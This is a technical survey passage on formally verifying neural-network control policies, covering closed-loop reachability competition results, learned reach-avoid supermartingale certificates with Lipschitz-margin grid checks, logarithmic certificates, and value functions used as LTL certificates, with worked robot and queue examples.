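Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a yearly competition for neural controllers in closed loop. Four tools attempted 12 problems on the same hardware. The table gives the times in seconds for three of the tools on some of the problems:

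| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | proved, 67 | proved, 825 |
| Airplane | 12 | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | refuted, 1.9 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | not proved |
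| Navigation, robust training | 4 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This can change the result. Immrax refuted a requirement for a single pendulum that the other three tools proved.

Whether a proof succeeds depends heavily on the size of the starting region. For the quadrotor, the positions and speeds each start between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach completed a proof only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004. Six variables have such a range, so covering the original region would take 10¹² of these smaller ones. CROWN-Reach completed a proof for the original region by splitting it into 1,024 pieces. CORA's proof for a pole on a cart covers 40% of the starting range in each of four dimensions, which is 2.6% of the starting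 region's volume.

How a controller is trained can matter more than which tool verifies it. Both navigation controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. This cut CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one.

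Sasaki and colleagues report some large speed-ups since 2025, but the tools proved and refuted essentially the same problems as the year before. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so these results are weak evidence about larger policies. Spacecraft docking remains unsolved. CORA's simulated runs look stable, but the set of states it computes grows very rapidly.

### Telling a coarse grid from an unsafe policy

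Suppose the line-following robot only has to get within 0.2 of the line eventually, and one cell covers all positions from 0.2 to 1.2. The probability of getting there in one step is 1 from position 0.2 and 0 from position 1.2, so the cell's probability interval for leaving is [0, 1]. In the worst case, the solver uses 0 at every step, so the bounds on the probability of ever arriving are also [0, 1].

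The true probability is 1, and ten cells of width 0.1 are enough to prove it. From any cell beyond [0.2, 0.3], the robot always moves to a cell closer to the line. From [0.2, 0.3], it gets within 0.2 of the line with probability at least 0.75 at each step.

A high upper bound on the failure probability is therefore no evidence against a policy, but a lower bound above the limit proves that the policy breaks the limit. For example, with 30 cells, the two-step failure probability of the line-following robot is at least 0.0563 from every start between 0.4 and 0.5, so the policy breaks a limit of 5%.

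Bacci and Parker's methods give no valid lower bound on the probability of failure, so a high upper bound could come from the policy or from a coarse abstraction. Simulating runs from the starting region with the highest upper bound helps to distinguish the two. If runs fail often, with a confidence interval to support the estimated failure rate, the policy is causing the high bound. If thousands of runs succeed, the abstraction is probably too coarse. A single failing run could be a rounding artefact, so CORA confirms each one with a set-based analysis of the same run.

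Comparing the bounds from two cell widths can show whether further refinement is worthwhile. For the robot's two-step requirement, widths of 0.05 and 0.01 give worst-case bounds of 0.1875 and 0.15. A straight line through these points reaches 0.141 at width zero, so a finer grid probably won't prove a limit of 14%. This extrapolation isn't a proof, but it takes almost no extra computation.

If finer cells barely change the bound, the error may come from another approximation. For the bouncing ball, rectangles with φ = 0.1 gave a bound of 0.63, and turning off merging at the same φ reduced it to 0.006.

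## Continuous state spaces: train a certificate and check it

A supermartingale certificate only requires checking that a function falls on average over one step from each state, whereas an abstraction into cells requires bounding the probability of moving from each cell to every other. Finding such a function is hard when the policy is a neural network and the system's dynamics are nonlinear. From 2022 on, Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger developed a method that trains a neural network V as a candidate certificate, checks it over the whole state space, and retrains it where the check fails.

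### Conditions for reaching a target safely

Suppose a policy must reach a target before it enters any unsafe state, with probability at least p from every starting state. A continuous, non-negative function V proves this if, for some fixed ε > 0:

1. V(s) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
2. V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
3. E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s) − ε in every state s outside the target where V(s) < 1/(1 − p).

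A function V of this kind is a reach-avoid supermartingale. For p = 0.99, V must be at least 100 on the unsafe states. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that the conditions are enough. In the proof, each run stops when it reaches the target or when V reaches 1/(1 − p), whichever happens first.

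- Until then, V is a ranking supermartingale with a starting value of at most 1, so almost every run stops, after at most 1/ε steps on average.
- V starts at 1 or less and never rises on average, so its expected value when the run stops is at most 1.
- Let q be the probability that a run stops because V reached 1/(1 − p). These runs contribute at least q/(1 − p) to the expected value, so q/(1 − p) ≤ 1, which means q ≤ 1 − p.
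- The other runs have probability at least p and stop in the target. They never met an unsafe state, because V would have reached 1/(1 − p) there.

The queue proofs for lower bounds used one function for safety and another for progress. Here a single function does both jobs.

The line-following robot's policy is u = −0.5x, and the floor adds noise w between −0.1 and 0.1, so x′ = 0.5x + w. The robot starts between 0.4 and 0.5 metres from the line, the target is any position within 0.2 metres, and positions more than 1 metre away are unsafe. For p = 0.99, let V(x) = 2|x| up to 0.5 metres, and let it rise linearly from there to 100 at 1 metre. V is at most 1 at the start. Between 0.2 and 0.5 metres, each step halves V on average, so V falls by at least 0.2, and further out it falls by more. The robot therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.99, and takes at most 1/0.2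 = 5 steps on average.

### The learner and the verifier

For a neural policy, nobody can usually write V down by hand. The loop searches for it:

1. Train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, and create an untrained network V.
2. Train V on a sample of states, with a loss that is positive wherever V breaks a condition.
3. Check the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the check finds violations, add those states to the training data and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, because V is a certificate.

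The proof depends only on step 3, so step 2 can use any shortcut that helps. For example, Badings and colleagues estimate each expected value during training from only 16 random noise samples. Unlike repeating a statistical test, retrying the loop with new random seeds is harmless, because a certificate that passes the check is valid however many attempts came before it.

In this version of the loop, the learner adjusts both V and the policy, with the policy's learning rate set to a tenth of V's. The proof therefore covers the adjusted policy, not the original, much as Delgrange and colleagues' guarantees covered only the distilled policy. Keeping the original policy unchanged requires freezing its weights and training only V. Badings and colleagues' results below all come from runs in which the policy could change, so they give little indication of how often the loop succeeds with a frozen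 policy.

### Checking a grid of points with a margin

The verifier tests the conditions at a finite grid of points and adds a margin that covers the states in between. The margin uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let L_π be the constant of the policy, L_f that of the dynamics (the next state as a function of state and action, with the noise held fixed) and L_V that of the certificate. Distances are sums of the differences in each coordinate. If a state s is within distance τ of a grid point g, then:

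- the policy's actions at s and g differ by at most L_π · τ,
- state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1) · τ,
- the next states under the same noise differ by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ,
- the values of V at those next states differ by at most L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ.

With K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1), the expected next value from s is at most τK higher than from g. The verifier therefore checks, at every grid point,

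E[V(s′) | g] < V_low(g) − τK

where V_low(g) is a lower bound on V over the cell around g. Badings and colleagues compute it by passing the whole cell through the network as a set of ranges. The version that Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee published in 2023 used V(g) − τL_V in place of V_low(g), so its total margin was τ(K + L_V).

For the robot, L_f = 1, L_π = 0.5 and the steep part of V has slope 198, so K = 198 × 1 × 1.5 = 297. The smallest fall is 0.2, so τ must be below about 0.0007, and covering the positions from 0.2 to 1 metre takes about 600 cells. The formula adds the change in the action to the change in the state, but here they have opposite signs because the policy steers against the robot's position. A verifier that took this into account would need only a third as many cells.

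An easy improvement is to use separate constants for how the next state depends on the state (L_fx) and on the action (L_fu). K then becomes L_V · (L_fx + L_fu · L_π). In a collision-avoidance task with L_fx = 3, L_fu = 0.2 and L_π of about 6, this reduces the factor multiplying L_V from 21 to 4.2.

The verifier must also bound the expected value of V over the noise. It divides the range of the noise into cells, multiplies the probability of each cell by the highest value V can take for noise in that cell, and adds the results. At x = 0.2, the robot's V is 0.4 and its true expected next value is 0.2. The bound is 0.22 with ten noise cells and 0.3 with two. With one cell, the bound is 0.4, the same as the current value of V, so the verifier rejects a valid certificate. Badings and colleagues use 144 noise cells for most of their two-dimensional tasks and 576 for collision avoidance, where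 the noise is stronger.

As with abstractions, the number of cells limits the method to few dimensions. The number grows even faster here, because τ bounds the sum of the differences over all coordinates, so each added coordinate requires narrower cells. In a state space 2 units wide in every direction, a uniform grid with τ = 0.01 has 40,000 cells in two dimensions, 27 million in three and about 26 billion in four.

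Refining the grid only where necessary saves much of this work. A hard violation is a grid point where V breaks a condition even without the margin, so no finer grid can help. A soft violation disappears if the margin shrinks enough. When every violation is soft, the verifier splits the affected cells and checks only the new ones. If it finds a hard violation, it stops refining and returns the violations to the learner.

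### Getting a smaller Lipschitz constant

Computing the smallest Lipschitz constant of a neural network exactly is intractable in general, so verifiers use an upper bound. The simplest one multiplies the constants of the layers, and it can be far too high. Consider a small network with inputs a and b:

output = ReLU(4a − b) + 2 · ReLU(b − a)

Changing a by 1 can change the two hidden values by 4 + 1 = 5 in total, and the output layer can double that. The simple bound is therefore 10, while the true constant is 4.

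Badings and colleagues improve the bound in two ways. First, they give less weight to hidden neurons that have less effect on the output. Here the first neuron counts half as much as the second, so the first layer's constant drops from 5 to 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 and the bound drops to 6. Second, they use the fact that ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|. For the x term, they can multiply the weight matrices before measuring them, which lets positive and negative weights cancel. This term gives 2 instead of 6, and averaging 2 and 6 gives 4, the exact answer.

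For larger networks, the bounds are still somewhat loose. On one task, they averaged 1.67, while the exact constants of the final policy networks averaged 0.88. But the bound takes 0.2 seconds to compute, while LipBaB, a solver that can find exact constants, needed 435 seconds on average for those networks. The loop computes new constants in every round, so the faster bound is the better choice.

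### Logarithmic certificates

Better bounds can't fix a more basic problem. V has to climb from at most 1 on the starting states to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones, so

L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1) / (distance between starting and unsafe states)

For p = 0.999999, V has to climb to a million. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of a certificate. The conditions become:

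1. V(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
2. V(s) ≥ ln(1/(1 − p)) in every unsafe state.
3. ln E[exp(V(s′)) | s] ≤ V(s) − ε in every state s outside the target where V(s) < ln(1/(1 − p)).

If V meets these conditions on a bounded state space, exp(V) is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the earlier proof applies. The network itself may take negative values.

For the robot, V(x) = c · (|x| − 0.5) works with c = 9.2 for p = 0.99 and c = 27.6 for p = 0.999999, up to rounding. The table compares this with the ordinary certificate from before, scaled to each p. The cells cover positions from 0.2 to 1 metre, and the counts assume exact expected values over the noise:

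| p | Ordinary: unsafe level | Slope | Cells | Logarithmic: unsafe level | Slope | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 600 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 13 |

The logarithm helps because it makes the margin a fixed percentage of the certificate's value. Adding τK to V multiplies exp(V) by e^(τK), so the margin is small where the certificate is small. The ordinary check subtracts the same amount everywhere, based on the steepest part of V. The robot's certificate falls by only 0.2 per step near the target, but the margin there was based on a slope that occurs only beyond 0.5 metres.

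By Jensen's inequality, ln E[exp(V(s′))] is never below E[V(s′)], so the third condition is harder for a given V to satisfy than a plain decrease in expected value. (The paper says "easier", evidently a slip.) In practice, this drawback matters much less than the benefit of the lower unsafe level.

### What the loop has proved

Badings and colleagues tested policies on tasks with two to four state variables. Both networks had three hidden layers of 128 neurons in the two- and three-dimensional tasks. Each task had ten random seeds and a limit of 30 minutes, and counted as failed if three or more seeds ran out of time. The table gives average times in seconds, without the initial training of the policy. The last column is for their own implementation of the 2023 method:

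| Task | State variables | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9999 | p = 0.999999 | Highest p with the 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 42 | 0.999 |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 109 | 110 | 138 | 175 | none |
| Pendulum | 2 | 71 | 85 | 107 | 137 | 0.8 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 68 | 94 | 122 | 137 | 0.8 |
| Larger linear system | 3 | 453 | 522 | 509 | 454 | none from 0.9 up |
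| Planar robot | 3 | 319 | 294 | 400 | failed | none |

The loop's running time rises only slowly with p, as expected from the cell counts for the line-following robot. Where the loop succeeded at p = 0.999999, it took at most about twice as long as at p = 0.9, although the permitted failure probability was 100,000 times smaller. To show by simulation, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million runs without a failure. That result would apply only to the starting distribution sampled, whereas the certificate covers every starting state.

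Most of the gain comes from the logarithms. On the pendulum, using logarithms without the better Lipschitz bounds proved p = 0.999999 in 218 seconds, while using the better bounds without logarithms proved nothing above 0.9. Proving even p = 0.8 for the planar robot required both.

The main limit is the number of dimensions. On a drone task with four state variables, the loop proved p = 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but only for five of the ten seeds. The set-based tools in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe handle some systems with 12 state variables. However, those tools prove statements about every permitted disturbance up to a deadline, while a reach-avoid certificate bounds a probability and needs no deadline.

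### Weaker assumptions and other checks

The margin exists only if the policy has a Lipschitz constant, so the method suits policies with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, but not those that switch between "left" and "right".

The certificate also assumes that the system never leaves the bounded region on which V is defined. In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that many systems have no such region. Without one, the expected value in the third condition is undefined. They fix this by also requiring V ≥ 1/(1 − p) outside the bounded region, which treats leaving it as a failure.

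This remedy works only for moderate thresholds. Suppose a gust can throw the robot out of the region with probability 0.00006 at each step. For p = 0.99, this adds at least 0.00006 × 100 = 0.006 to the expected value of V, so V still decreases in expectation if it would otherwise fall by 0.2. For p = 0.999999, the gust adds at least 0.00006 × 1,000,000 = 60. No certificate can exist in that case, because V starts at 1 or less and must decrease in expectation.

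Cao and colleagues compare several alternatives, which they call barrier-like conditions because the function acts as a barrier between starting and unsafe states. One is a pair of functions, the first to show that runs stay safe and the second to show that they make progress. In the form they examine, the first function must cover the time after the run reaches the target as well. With normally distributed noise, for example, a run may leave a bounded safe region almost surely in the end, and then the pair proves nothing, even if most runs reach the target first. (The queue proofs avoided this by ending the run when the queue emptied.)

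A more widely applicable condition uses a bounded function h and a number λ between 0 and 1:

- h ≥ p on starting states, h ≤ 1 on the target and h ≤ 0 on unsafe states,
- h(s) ≤ λ · E[h(s′) | s] on all safe states outside the target.

Let t be the step when a run reaches the target or becomes unsafe. Applying the last inequality repeatedly shows that h at the start is at most the expected value of λᵗ · h at step t. Runs that reach the target contribute at most their probability, runs that become unsafe contribute at most 0, and runs that do neither contribute nothing because λᵗ shrinks to 0. The probability of reaching the target safely is therefore at least p. The condition has the form of a Bellman equation with discount factor λ, relaxed to an inequality. It allows h to be negative and doesn't require a region that the system never leaves. For a single starting state, a suitable h and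 λ always exist if p is strictly below the true probability.

The choice of condition can decide whether the loop succeeds. On a simple linear system with p = 0.8, using networks with two hidden layers of four neurons, Cao and colleagues' loop found an h in 22 seconds but found no reach-avoid supermartingale.

Neural networks aren't always the best template for a certificate. On two systems with polynomial dynamics, the loop found no certificate within its limit of ten rounds, but semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, found polynomial certificates in at most about 18 seconds, for thresholds up to 0.65 and 0.90. A failed loop is therefore poor evidence that no certificate exists. The certificate networks were tiny, though, with at most eight neurons per layer. Neither system contains a neural policy, and the semidefinite programming method doesn't transfer directly to ReLU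 policies because a ReLU network isn't a polynomial.

An SMT solver can replace the grid. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes loops that train a candidate certificate on samples and then use an SMT solver to check it over the whole state space. The solver works directly with the equations of the model and the network, so the check needs no Lipschitz margin, and any counterexample it finds can be added to the training data. According to Badings and colleagues, SMT solving doesn't scale to large networks and grids don't scale to many dimensions. An SMT check is therefore worth trying when the policy and the certificate can both be small.

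### When the loop fails

The loop of training and checking may never finish. A timeout does not reveal whether the policy is dangerous or the proof method is too weak, but there is a separate test for each likely cause.

**The margin is too large.** This is the easiest cause to test for, because the verifier already has the numbers and can recheck every violation with the margin set to zero. If they all disappear, V looks correct at the grid points and the grid is too coarse. Dividing the smallest remaining fall by K gives a rough estimate of the τ required, and from that the number of cells. If the computer can handle that many, the refinement can continue. If it can't, the user has to reduce K, for instance with a logarithmic certificate or by retraining the policy with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, as Badings and colleagues did in their main experiments. Slow policies are especially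 prone to this problem. An ordinary certificate starts at 1 or less, so if runs take 1,000 steps on average to reach the target, the guaranteed fall in V is at most 0.001 per step, and the margin can't exceed that.

Some violations may remain at zero margin only because the noise cells are too coarse, which makes the verifier overestimate the expected value, as it did with a single noise cell for the robot. Doubling the number of noise cells at the failing points shows whether this is the cause.

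**The policy doesn't meet the requirement.** If violations persist after both of these tests, the user can freeze the current policy and simulate it from a starting state near the violations. For p = 0.99, 16 or more failures in 1,000 independent runs show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is above 1%. In that case, no certificate for p = 0.99 can exist, and training V further won't help unless the policy changes too. If the loop adjusts the policy, the test has to use the latest version. For p = 0.999999, simulation can reveal a bad policy, but confirming a good one takes a very large number of runs, so it helps to run the loop at a lower threshold first. If the loop can prove 0.99 but not 0.999999, the user still has a valid proof for 0.99.

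**The certificate network is too small, or its training is stuck.** This is a plausible cause when the simulated policy does well but hard violations keep appearing in new places. Training a wider V on the same states, with the policy fixed, tests for it. In Cao and colleagues' linear system, the search for a reach-avoid supermartingale at p = 0.8 failed after 153 seconds with four neurons per layer and succeeded in 31 seconds with eight. Four neurons per layer had been enough for p = 0.6.

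If a wider network doesn't help, the training settings may be the problem. Badings and colleagues also started the loop from policies trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms for three different lengths of time. On the pendulum at p = 0.999999, five of the 12 combinations of algorithm and training length failed with one setting of two loss parameters, and none failed with another. The second setting failed for four combinations on other tasks, so it is worth trying at least two settings before concluding that the policy is the problem.

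## Using the value function as the proof, and testing it on finite models

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the policy's value function during training. This function rises on average on the way to a rewarded state, because fewer steps of discounting remain, whereas a certificate has to fall on the way to its goal. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and colleagues, May 2026) shows that, with a suitable reward, subtracting the value function V from a constant C gives a certificate. If the policy meets an LTL requirement almost surely and its waiting times have a common bound, W = C − V is a Streett supermartingale, provided C is at least as large as any value V can take.

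The reward suitable for the proof usually differs from the training reward. The user defines a new reward for each Streett pair (A, B) of the automaton and computes the trained policy's value function under it. The network's weights don't change, so the proof covers the original policy.

The checker then tests the usual conditions on an invariant I. On average, W must fall by at least some fixed ε in states of A outside B, and may rise only in B. If W passes, the proof is valid no matter how the user obtained W.

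### A reward for arriving

The first reward design pays 1 in every state of B and in every state from which the policy never visits A or B again. Let U be the set of all these states. The constant is C = 1/(1 − γ), the value of earning 1 at every step forever. The theorem assumes that

- I is an invariant,
- from every state in I, the run reaches U with probability 1,
- from every state of I in A but not in B, the expected hitting time of U is at most H, with the same H for all of them.

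The proof is short:

1. Outside U, the reward is 0, so the Bellman equation reads V(s) = γE[V(s′)]. The expected next value is therefore higher than V(s) by (1 − γ)E[V(s′)]. This is never negative, so W doesn't rise outside U.
2. A run that reaches U after τ steps earns at least 1 there, discounted by γ^τ. So V(s) ≥ E[γ^τ], and by Jensen's inequality this is at least γ^E[τ].
3. In A outside B, E[τ] is at most H. So V(s) ≥ γ^H, and W falls by at least ε = (1 − γ)γ^(H−1).
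4. In the states from which the policy never visits A or B again, it earns 1 forever. There V = C, so W is 0 and stays 0.

A delivery robot in the hall stays there with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to the base, where it parks. The requirement is again F b ∧ G ¬h, whose automaton has A = {waiting, failed} and B = ∅. Only (base, reached) gives a reward. With γ = 0.9, V is 10 in (base, reached), 9 in (base, waiting) and 7.36 in (hall, waiting), so W is 0, 1 and 2.64 respectively. From the hall, the expected next W is 0.5 × 2.64 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.82, which is 0.82 lower than the current W.

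In this example, choosing the rewarded states requires knowing that the parked robot never enters the stairwell, which is already the safety half of the proof. For larger systems, finding these states is usually unrealistic, as Abate and colleagues acknowledge. This problem does not arise for GF b, because A can be the whole state space and the reward is then 1 in B. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata convert any LTL requirement into this form, provided that the policy also makes the automaton's choices.

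### Penalties along the way

The second design needs only the requirement. It gives a reward r_B in states of B, a penalty r_A in states of A outside B, and 0 elsewhere. It also changes the discount factor, which is γ in states with a reward or penalty and 1 in all others. The certificate is W = r_B/(1 − γ) − V.

The theorem assumes an invariant and a number H such that, from every state in it, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is at most H. The reward for B must also be large enough:

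r_B / r_A ≥ (1/γ^(H+1) − 1) / (1 − γ)

The proof again follows from the Bellman equation. In states outside both A and B, V(s) = E[V(s′)], so W stays constant on average. In a state of A outside B, V(s) = −r_A + γE[V(s′)], and therefore

E[V(s′)] − V(s) = r_A + (1 − γ)E[V(s′)]

This is positive unless V is very negative. V cannot be that negative, because the large reward for B outweighs the penalties that follow it. Only the penalties before the run's next visit to B can then make V negative, and these average at most r_A(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ), so V is at least −r_A(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). Substituting this bound shows that W falls by at least r_A · γ^H.

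The required ratio grows exponentially with H. At γ = 0.99, it is 8.4 for H = 7 but about 2.3 million for H = 1,000. Rewards that differ this much in size would make the value function difficult to learn. A simpler argument, which isn't in the paper, avoids this growth. All future penalties add up to at most r_A/(1 − γ), so a reward of γ · r_A/(1 − γ) in B always offsets the penalties that follow. At γ = 0.99, a ratio of 99 is enough for every H.

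Another drawback of the unusual discounting is that the Bellman equation doesn't always determine V. If a run stays forever in states without rewards, the equation only requires V to equal its own expected next value, and any constant satisfies that. The correct value is 0, which value iteration gives automatically if it starts from 0, but a program that solves the equations directly has to set it. Abate and colleagues leave open how well standard learning algorithms cope with this kind of discounting.

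### An example with a continuous state

Both designs apply to the line-following robot, whose distance from the line follows x′ = 0.5x + w, with w uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. In Abate and colleagues' version, the robot starts at x = 100 and must settle permanently between −1 and 1 without first going below −1.

After six steps, halving has reduced 100 to 1.56, and the noise can have changed this by at most 0.2, so the robot is still outside the band. After seven steps, it is between 0.58 and 0.98. Once inside the band, it can't leave, since even a step from the edge takes it no further out than 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The automaton has three states, "approaching", "settled" and "failed", and one Streett pair, with A = {approaching, failed} and B = ∅.

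Abate and colleagues therefore use H = 7. Strictly, H should be 8, because their automaton lags one step behind the robot. Using 8 raises the ratio their theorem requires at γ = 0.99 from 8.37 to 9.47. They chose r_B = 10 and r_A = 1, which satisfies both requirements.

In the first design, the value at the start is 100 × 0.99⁸ = 92.27, so W = 7.73. W drops to 6.79 after one step, then to 5.85, and reaches 0 when the automaton switches. In the second design, W starts at 1,007.73 and drops to 1,006.79 and then 1,005.85. The two certificates differ only by the constant 1,000. Since B is empty, the robot never earns r_B, so the ratio doesn't affect the drops in this example.

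### Eight requirements on a slippery grid

Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20-by-20 grid with walls, holes (h) and five labelled zones (a to e). A move takes the robot in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. If a wall or the edge blocks the way, the robot stays where it is. A fifth action, "stay", always keeps the robot in place.

For each of eight requirements, they took one policy that meets it almost surely and one that doesn't. The procedure for each policy was:

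1. Build the product with the automaton, and use all states reachable from a fixed starting state as the invariant.
2. For each Streett pair, solve the Bellman equations for V as a system of linear equations.
3. Compute W = C − V and its expected next value in every state of the invariant, and check all the conditions.
4. Compute the satisfaction probability separately with the model checker PRISM.

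The certificates passed for all eight satisfying policies, and PRISM gave a probability of 1.0 for each. The check failed for all eight of the other policies. Their satisfaction probabilities were:

| Requirement | Automaton states | Streett pairs | Probability for the failing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F b | 2 | 1 | 0.1760 |
| F b ∧ G ¬h | 3 | 1 | 0.4532 |
| FG e ∧ G ¬h | 3 | 2 | 0.1051 |
| GF b | 2 | 1 | 0.2169 |
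| GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬h | 6 | 1 | 0.8333 |
| GF (a ∨ b) → FG ¬e | 7 | 2 | 0.0207 |
| F (c ∧ F (d ∧ GF a ∧ GF b)) ∧ G ¬h | 6 | 1 | 0.0771 |
| GF a → GF (b ∨ c) | 3 | 1 | 0.0739 |

The requirements cover every class in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy, but the models are tiny. The largest product has at most 400 × 7 = 2,800 states, and no experiment used a countably infinite or continuous state space.

### What the agreement with PRISM shows

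The experiment tests only the proofs and the code, because the results are determined in advance if the theorems are right. On a finite chain, a satisfying policy has a finite expected hitting time from every reachable state, and the largest of these finitely many times is a common bound. The assumptions therefore hold and W must pass. For a failing policy, no function can pass, because passing would prove something false. The test is still useful because published proofs can contain errors, as Brázdil and colleagues found in their own.

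By the same reasoning, if W fails on a finite model, the policy violates the requirement with positive probability, provided that the invariant contains only reachable states, the arithmetic is exact, and the user has identified the rewarded states correctly (or, in the second design, made r_B large enough). In an infinite state space, W can fail even when the policy meets the requirement almost surely, because V is only approximate, the invariant includes states that no run reaches, or the waiting times have no common bound.

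A failed check also shows where the policy goes wrong. Suppose the delivery robot leaves the hall for the base with probability 0.4 and falls onto the stairs with probability 0.1, where it remains. With γ = 0.9, the first design gives:

| Product state | W | Expected next W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (hall, waiting) | 4.11 | 3.45 | falls, as required |
| (base, waiting) | 1 | 0 | falls, as required |
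| (base, reached) | 0 | 0 | does not rise, as required |
| (stairs, waiting) | 10 | 10 | should fall but doesn't |
| (stairs, failed) | 10 | 10 | should fall but doesn't |

The check passes in the hall, even though one run in five ends on the stairs. It fails only on the stairs, where the robot gets stuck.

None of the failing policies in the experiment had a satisfaction probability close to 1. This limitation is less important for exact value functions. If the robot fell onto the stairs with probability 10⁻¹² instead of 0.1, the last two rows of the table would be unchanged, and the check would fail just as clearly. But an invariant would probably leave out the stairs if it were built from simulated runs or by software that rounds 10⁻¹² to zero. Nearly perfect policies are therefore an important test for any version of the method that relies on samples.

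On a finite model of this size, the certificate adds little to the verdict, because a graph search already decides, without solving for V, whether a requirement holds almost surely. The method is worth studying because it might extend to state spaces where no such search is possible.

### Policies whose waiting times have no common bound

Both theorems assume a common bound H on expected waiting times, which Abate and colleagues use as a sufficient condition. The following argument, which is not in their paper, shows that the bound is also necessary for a certificate of this form to exist.

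Discounting keeps W between 0 and a constant K, which is 1/(1 − γ) in the first design and (r_B + r_A)/(1 − γ) in the second. As with any Streett supermartingale, a run from s visits A at most W(s)/ε times on average before it reaches B. Since W(s) is at most K, this average is at most K/ε for every state s.

The stable queue, which admits arrivals with probability 0.6, violates this condition. The queue can reach every length, so the invariant must contain them all. A queue of length n takes 5n steps on average to empty, so for any K and ε, some length has an expected emptying time above K/ε. The queue still returns to empty infinitely often with probability 1, and W(n) = n proves this because it is unbounded.

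With a reward of 1 for an empty queue and γ = 0.99, solving the Bellman equation gives

W(n) = 100 − 42.7 × 0.955ⁿ

This function falls on average at every length above zero, but the fall shrinks as the length grows. It is 0.27 at length 10, 0.004 at length 100 and below 10⁻²⁰ at length 1,000, so no fixed ε works. Allowing negative values, as *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* does, would not help, because adding a constant makes any bounded function non-negative.

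For this queue, taking a logarithm solves the problem, because ln(V(0)/V(n)) equals 0.046n, a multiple of the certificate that works. This isn't a general method, since the average of a logarithm can behave differently from the logarithm of an average. But it suggests that a value function can contain useful information even when C − V fails. Any transformed version can be tested with the same check.

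A limit on the queue's length restores the common bound. If the waiting room holds 50 people, the queue takes at most 250 steps on average to empty from any length. But in a continuous state space, limiting the size of the region isn't always enough. Suppose a position starts anywhere between 0 and 1, doubles at each step, and has to reach 1. It takes one step from 0.5, ten from 0.001 and twenty from 0.000001. It reaches 1 from every positive starting point, but there is no common bound, so no certificate of this form exists.

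Value functions under these rewards therefore work for fewer policies than Streett supermartingales in general. They need one bound on the expected number of visits that holds for all states, while by Kura and Unno's result a Streett supermartingale needs only that the expected number be finite from each state. The lending casino of Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy has no Streett supermartingale, so no value function under these rewards can serve as one.

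### When the fall is smaller than the rounding error

A common bound can exist and still be too large to be useful. For γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, the first design guarantees a fall of only

0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0000004

W can be close to 100 in such a state. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.000008 apart near 100, so they can't represent the fall. 64-bit numbers are precise enough, but a linear solver that stops at an error of 0.000001 could still hide the fall. If W is wrong by up to e in each state, the computed fall can be wrong by up to 2e.

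A higher discount factor helps up to a point. For H = 1,000:

| γ | Guaranteed fall | Highest possible W | Gap between 32-bit numbers near that W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0000004 | 100 | 0.000008 |
| 0.999 | 0.00037 | 1,000 | 0.00006 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00009 | 10,000 | 0.001 |

The guaranteed fall is largest when γ = 1 − 1/H, which is 0.999 here. Above that value, W gets larger while the guaranteed fall gets smaller.

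The real fall can be much larger than the guaranteed one. If a run that reaches the rewarded states earns 1 there forever, the fall is at least 100 times larger at γ = 0.99. Random waiting times also increase the fall, because runs that arrive early are discounted much less. A policy that reaches U with probability 0.001 at each step takes 1,000 steps on average, but at γ = 0.99 the randomness alone raises the fall to at least 0.0009. The hardest case is a policy that always takes the full 1,000 steps, such as one that moves a robot through a long corridor.

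In the second design, even a tiny error in V can also make the check fail for a policy that meets the requirement. W must not rise in states outside A and B, and its expected next value there exactly equals its current value, which leaves no margin for error. A program could allow small rises, but the result would then need an extra argument to be a proof.

### Value functions learned from samples

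For large or continuous state spaces, practitioners have to estimate V from sampled runs, usually with a neural network. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published test of Abate and colleagues' rewards with a learned value function, though related work gives some idea of what to expect.

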